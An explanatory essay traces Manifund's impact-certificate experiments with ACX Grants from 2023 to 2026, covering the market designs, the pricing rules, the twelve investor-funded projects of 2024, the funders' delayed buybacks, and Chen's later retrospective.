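In his judging notes, *Austin's Scores*, Chen wrote that the investors, himself included, were probably not very good at picking winners. He thought Alexander had chosen better in the first round of ACX Grants. But those grants were much larger, so they may have attracted more capable applicants or paid for more of their time. Chen's first impressions were not reliable either. He had liked OPTIC from the start, but he doubted that Manifolio would ever be finished and thought the Base Rate Times looked like a scam.

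His valuations were uncertain too. He had expected to spend his time comparing different kinds of impact, but he mostly checked whether people had done what they promised. He noticed that a project's cost influenced his valuations, and said he could be persuaded to double or halve any of them. A change of that size would determine whether investors in OPTIC and Manifolio made or lost money.

The trial showed that the market mechanism works, but it could not show that investors choose better than a grantmaker, because neither it nor the smaller trials that followed had a comparison group. For comparison, Alexander could have chosen from the same proposals in March with the same budget, and judges who did not know who had picked which proposals could have valued both sets in September.

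The money's effect is also unclear. Alexander thought most of the projects would have happened anyway, but Howard said that without the money he would probably have given up on Manifolio or built a much simpler version for himself.

### The Manifold Community Fund

From November 2023 to February 2024, Manifund ran another impact market, this time for projects that would help Manifold's users. It paid $16,000 to 12 projects. In a 2024 retrospective, Manifund described three changes it had wanted to test before the next ACX Grants round.

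The judges now valued projects and offered to buy certificates every month. Manifund's *January 15th Evaluation Results* lists seven valuations of one contributor's work, ranging from $500 to $5,000. Founders found the judges' comments useful, but nobody accepted an offer before the last round. The offers covered only the work done so far, so anyone who expected more progress was better off waiting. The Manifold team also tired of judging. Fewer of them took part each month, and the final valuations came a month late.

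Manifund also added an automated market maker, a program that buys or sells certificates at any time at a price set by a formula. In 2023, investors had to find someone to trade with, and they hardly traded after the auctions. They traded more once they could trade with the program, but its prices were too high. People who thought a project was overvalued could not bet against it unless they already owned shares. The program also needed money and certificates to start with, which pushed up the initial valuations.

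The last change was to drop the auction. Founders chose how much they wanted to raise and offered shares at a fixed price. This was easier to explain, but founders could no longer set a minimum below the amount they hoped to raise, so asking for more made them more likely to get nothing. Manifund concluded that the simpler method had caused more confusion and brought the auction back for the larger market in 2024.

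Manifund thought a simple prize would have worked just as well, because the best projects in the Community Fund had received no money from investors at the start. The reward at the end may have encouraged people to do the work, but a prize would have done that without certificates, valuations or a market maker.

### Two essay contests

Manifund had already tried to let investors buy shares in entries to Open Philanthropy's prize contest for essays about AI, but it did not secure an official partnership in time. Few writers used the site, and none of the winning essays came through it.

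Manifold tried again with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China. It offered $6,000 in prizes for essays that made a bold prediction about the country's future, and paid ChinaTalk to organise and promote the contest. Manifund's list of past rounds shows nine entries for the contest, which Lily Ottinger won with an essay on a second Sino-Soviet split. Most of the essays lacked the concrete predictions that Manifold had hoped to turn into markets. The certificates also confused the competitors and attracted no investors. An essay takes time to write but costs almost nothing, so few writers would have needed an investor to begin.

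## The 2024 market for applications that ACX Grants did not fund

The second round of ACX Grants gave Alexander and Manifund projects for a larger market. Alexander had received 351 proposals and funded 34. Anyone who thought he had misjudged one of the other 317 could now fund it and perhaps sell their stake to him a year later.

### How a rejected application reached the market

In his call for applications, Alexander let founders choose whether Manifund could convert their application into an impact certificate and offer it to investors if he turned them down. To founders, this would look like an ordinary grant, perhaps with some advice from an investor, and they would not need to follow the price of the certificates.

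Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* that he rejected most of these proposals for lack of money and left some as test cases for the market. So investors could not assume that he thought a rejected project was unlikely to succeed.

Proposals about AI safety or building the effective altruism community were more likely than others to end up on the market. Alexander found them hard to judge and worried about conflicts of interest, so he hesitated to fund them himself. He warned these applicants that the market might be their only route to funding.

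These were also the two fields where he thought the market's incentives were especially dangerous, because investors face no penalty for the harm a project does. He and Manifund had kept both out of their earlier markets. This time they planned to screen every proposal and remove any that risked severe harm. They would also encourage retroactive funders not to reward a project that had looked dangerous at the start, even if it turned out well.

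When the market opened in March 2024, Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten why he had rejected a few of the projects, and sometimes what would change his mind. David Denkenberger, who works on surviving a global technological collapse, wanted $25,000 to turn a hybrid car into an electrical generator. Alexander doubted that anyone except Denkenberger would know how to do this after a collapse, but said he would happily buy the certificate if the method became public enough for an average community of survivors to use.

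Another founder wanted to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore. A surprising number of people have joined the rationality movement after reading this fan fiction. Alexander had turned the project down because people got angry the last time someone spent charitable money this way. He thought he could buy the certificate "without looking like a crazy person" if an investor paid for the project and evidence showed that it worked. He had not predicted that the project would fail, so the market would mainly have made it easier for him to justify funding it.

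### Charitable dollars

In 2023 only accredited investors could buy certificates. In 2024 anyone could, but Manifund would pay them in charitable dollars, which they could give to charitable projects but not withdraw. Manifund's team had suggested this change on Astral Codex Ten after the first trial. The change let them admit ordinary people without the approvals that US regulators require of anything resembling a stock market.

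If a project won a prize of twice its original valuation, someone who had invested $100 in it would have $200 to give away. The original $100 was tax-deductible because it counted as a donation to Manifund. This deduction removed one of the drawbacks Alexander's lawyer had pointed out in 2022, although investors did not get a second deduction for the profit.

For a donor who had already chosen a project, a certificate was better than a plain donation because it cost the same and might return money to give again. But nobody could get rich this way, so the market had to attract people who wanted more influence over where charitable money goes.

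### Five funders and no prize fund

Five retroactive funders agreed to take part. Two were the next round of ACX Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses on humanity's long-term future and whose largest backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The other three were the Animal Welfare Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Manifund told investors that the funders together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year.

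None of the funders had set aside money for certificates. When an Astral Codex Ten reader asked how much was reserved, Alexander said none was. He said he would have perhaps $250,000 of his own the following year, plus whatever other people gave, and would treat finished projects and new proposals equally. A successful certificate could therefore lose out to a good new application. In 2023, investors had known that $20,000 was reserved for certificates.

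Alexander warned that most projects would suit only one or two of the five funders. He also said in advance that he would not buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, because he did not want many tiny claims. If investors bought in at a valuation of $10,000 and he later valued the project at $5,000, they would lose half their money. At $4,900, they would lose all of it unless another funder bought the certificates.

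In its *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, Manifund planned to send each funder the project descriptions and the founders' updates at the end of 2024. The funders would then choose their valuations and make offers, which investors could accept or refuse. Manifund urged the funders to publish how they would value projects and how much they expected to spend, but left both decisions to them.

### What a successful project was worth

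Alexander proposed that a funder set the price by starting from what it would have granted the proposal and adjusting for the project's success. In his example, the Long-Term Future Fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50 percent chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference instead and it goes well, the fund should pay $40,000, because the investor has removed the risk of failure.

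Let V be what a success is worth to the funder and p the funder's estimate of the chance of success. The funder should grant at most pV beforehand. An investor who pays that amount for all the certificates, and believes the chance of success is q, expects to receive qV, which is a profit only if q is greater than p. In the conference example, an investor who spends $20,000 expects to receive $24,000 if they believe the chance of success is 60 percent, but only $16,000 if they believe it is 40 percent.

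The funder expects to pay no more on average than it would have with direct grants, since a 50% chance of paying $40,000 averages out to $20,000. Investors profit only if they know something the funder did not.

Alexander's launch post gives a second example, a $50,000 proposal to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway. He rejects it because he expects the lobbying to fail, and you buy half the certificates for $25,000. The law passes, and an animal charity decides that it would have spent up to $75,000 to get it, so you receive $37,500. You make a 50 percent profit, but only because the lobbying worked. To expect a profit when you bought the certificates, you would have had to believe that the law had more than a two-thirds chance of passing.

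Commenters on Manifund's EA Forum announcement found a gap in the rule. One imagined a $10 project that a funder thinks has a 1 percent chance of producing $100 in value. Its expected value is $1, so the funder turns it down. A better-informed investor pays for it, and it succeeds. If the rule starts from the grant the funder would have made, which is zero, dividing by 1 percent gives zero. If it starts from the most the project was worth to the funder beforehand, which is $1, the result is $100. Another commenter favoured the $100 but added that each funder would decide for itself.

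The first commenter also objected that a retroactive funder might pay $10 for an obviously good project that a $1 grant would have funded. A third commenter replied that Alexander had already chosen which applications to fund, so the obvious bargains should be gone. This answers the objection well for proposals he had judged and rejected, but less well for the AI safety proposals he had been unable to judge.

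The founder of such a project might also write a bad application on purpose, pay the $1 herself after the rejection, and collect the $10. The third commenter thought funders could refuse to buy from anyone who did this, as long as they rarely had to refuse.

Someone who had discussed the design with Alexander at length worried more about the investors, who seemed to be taking extra risk without being paid for it. The critic who had raised the $10 example concluded that there was really no mechanism, that funders would do whatever they liked, and that some investors would feel misled.

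Alexander came to a similar view of the rule in 2025. He had promised to judge the certificates by the same standards as new applications, but he now called this "meaningless/underspecified", because finished projects, unlike new ones, have a track record. He could either ask his evaluators what each result was worth, or disguise the finished projects as new proposals and see how much the evaluators would give them. The disguise seemed closer to what he had promised, but he had trouble working out how to do it.

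### Twelve funded projects

About 140 of the 317 unfunded applicants were interested in the market and eligible for it. By the launch, only 44 had answered Manifund's emails, signed the documents and appeared on the site. The number later rose to 53.

Investors funded 12 of these projects to the minimum their founders had set, for a total of about $50,000. Alexander's direct grants that year totaled more than 25 times as much. The Bangalore books and Denkenberger's car reached their minimum, according to the Manifold prediction market *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. So did a group that sues on behalf of chickens, an online psychiatry journal, a platform to help migrants start small businesses and a group called AI Safety Tokyo.

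The investors paid high prices. Manifund put the combined valuation of the 12 projects at about $200,000, so on average the investors got only a quarter of the certificates for their $50,000, and the founders kept most of the rest. This changes the calculation above, which assumes that the investor owns the whole project. If a founder raises $10,000 by selling a quarter of a project with an even chance of success, a funder that would have granted it $10,000 at the start pays $20,000 after it succeeds. The investor receives a quarter of that, or $5,000, and so loses half the money even though the project succeeded.

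For the investors as a group to break even, funders would have had to value the 12 projects at a total of about $200,000, nearly as much as Alexander expected to contribute to his next round. Some of the projects may have been worth several times what they raised, especially if their founders worked for little pay. But the investors' returns depended on how much funders would value the work, as well as on whether it succeeded.

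Manifund was disappointed by how few people invested or even commented. One project, an anti-mosquito drone, attracted many small donors after it spread on Twitter, but Alexander had already funded it directly. Manifund thought he had funded most of the obviously good projects, which left investors with the ones whose merits were harder to see. The projects were also so varied that investors had trouble comparing them, and the funders' broad goals made the payout hard to predict.

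The auctions confused founders and investors alike, and Manifund considered moving to something modelled on the SAFE contracts that start-ups use.

### The $500 investors

Halfway through, Manifund tried to bring in more investors by offering volunteers $500 each to buy certificates, if they would study the projects and explain their choices in public. Within a few days 26 people had applied, and Manifund accepted 24. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, provided all the money. He gave one participant, Jason, another $5,000 to invest after noticing the quality of Jason's comments.

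Manifund says the group helped allocate about $17,000, which equals the 24 budgets plus Jason's extra money. If all of it went to projects that reached their minimum, one donor supplied about a third of the money in the market.

Manifund called the programme a huge success. Founders got detailed questions and feedback, and the 17 participants who filled in a survey rated their enjoyment at 3.8 out of 5 on average. But most projects needed far more than $500, so participants had to persuade one another or find larger donors. Only a few made much use of the chat channel set up for this. Some participants strongly disliked being told to seek a profit.

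They also had none of their own money at stake, although that risk was supposed to make investors careful. The programme was close to ordinary regranting with very small budgets. In its best result, a donor noticed someone with good judgement and gave that person more to spend, which can also happen through regranting.

### Waiting for the funders

Manifund planned to collect valuations at the end of 2024 but did not do so on time. In mid-2025, Alexander's next call for applications included a question from an investor asking whether he had forgotten the certificates. He joked that he had, until Chen reminded him the month before. Participants could now request retroactive funding through a form.

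That September, users of the betting site Manifold were still waiting to settle its market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* at a profit. Of the 20 projects it listed, 19 stood at 50 percent, which suggests that hardly anyone had bet. When Alexander announced the 2025 grants in October, he wrote that he had not yet got to the certificates and would announce the purchases once they happened.

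As of early December 2026, neither Alexander nor any of the other four funders seems to have reported buying a certificate from the 2024 market. The last two entries on the *Manifund* page of an index of the blog, ending in January 2026, concern payments to the 2025 grantees and a party for them in San Francisco. None of the post titles from January to mid-April in Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) suggests an announcement either. The funders may have bought certificates privately, but Alexander had promised to announce his purchases.

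The founders had received their money in 2024, so the delay mostly hurt the investors, who had in effect made donations. The delay has also kept the market from producing the evidence it was designed to produce. Nobody has compared the 12 projects that investors chose with the 41 they passed over or the ones Alexander funded himself.

### Chen's verdict in 2026

In 2026 Chen proposed a session called "What's next for impact markets?" at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. He then wrote a retrospective on what he thought had gone wrong and why he had not given up.

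Manifund had hoped to prove the idea with small trials and then expand. Chen now thinks an impact market that small is not worth the complication. Few people have the skill of a good angel investor, and coordinating investors, founders and judges takes a lot of work. A $5,000 project needs much of the same explanation and judging as a $500,000 one. He hopes AI models can reduce this work by helping to price unusual projects.

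For many projects, he would rather the founder start an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, whose charter includes a social purpose. A small charitable fund could buy shares at the start. If the work went well, a large foundation could pay the company a prize, or buy shares at a higher price and let the early investors sell theirs. This offers nearly everything an impact market was meant to offer, and courts and investors already understand shares.

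Selling shares in a company would have solved some of the problems of 2024, since shareholders can withdraw their profits and nobody has to learn a new kind of auction. But a company that gives away books has no paying customers. Its shares are worth something only if a foundation pays for the results, so its investors would depend on the same few buyers.

Chen still considers impact markets the best way yet found to coordinate charity on a large scale. In business, markets direct trillions of dollars without a central planner, and he expects the AI boom to bring far more money into philanthropy than a few grantmakers can allocate well. Also, much of the AI safety work he admires happens inside existing charities, which cannot sell shares.

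A larger market would spread the fixed costs over more money. Someone would still have to commit that money, though. A commenter on Chen's retrospective pointed out that people have little incentive to invest unless they are certain that good work will be paid for. Chen replied that Manifund had never done really large retroactive funding and had little money of its own to spend, but would gladly help a donor who wanted to try.

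For now, he plans to demonstrate the idea with pretend money. Manifund would estimate the impact of past grants, publish the spreadsheets and show which funders would have made a profit. He compares this to the early work of GiveWell, which became influential by publishing its analyses of charities, though Manifund might start by rating funds instead.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries this on Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. In 2023 Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000 of the roughly $600,000 it raised that year. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an AI safety organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised in 2023.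 By this estimate, the regrantors' hypothetical stake is now worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire $5.2 million budget.

The calculation assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year and leaves out dilution. A start-up usually issues new shares each time it raises money, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three years after 2023, the stake would be worth about $3.9 million, less than the programme's budget. Coefficient Giving's grant is also mostly a bet on what Resolution will do next, so a retroactive funder would still have to work out what the research at Timaeus had achieved.
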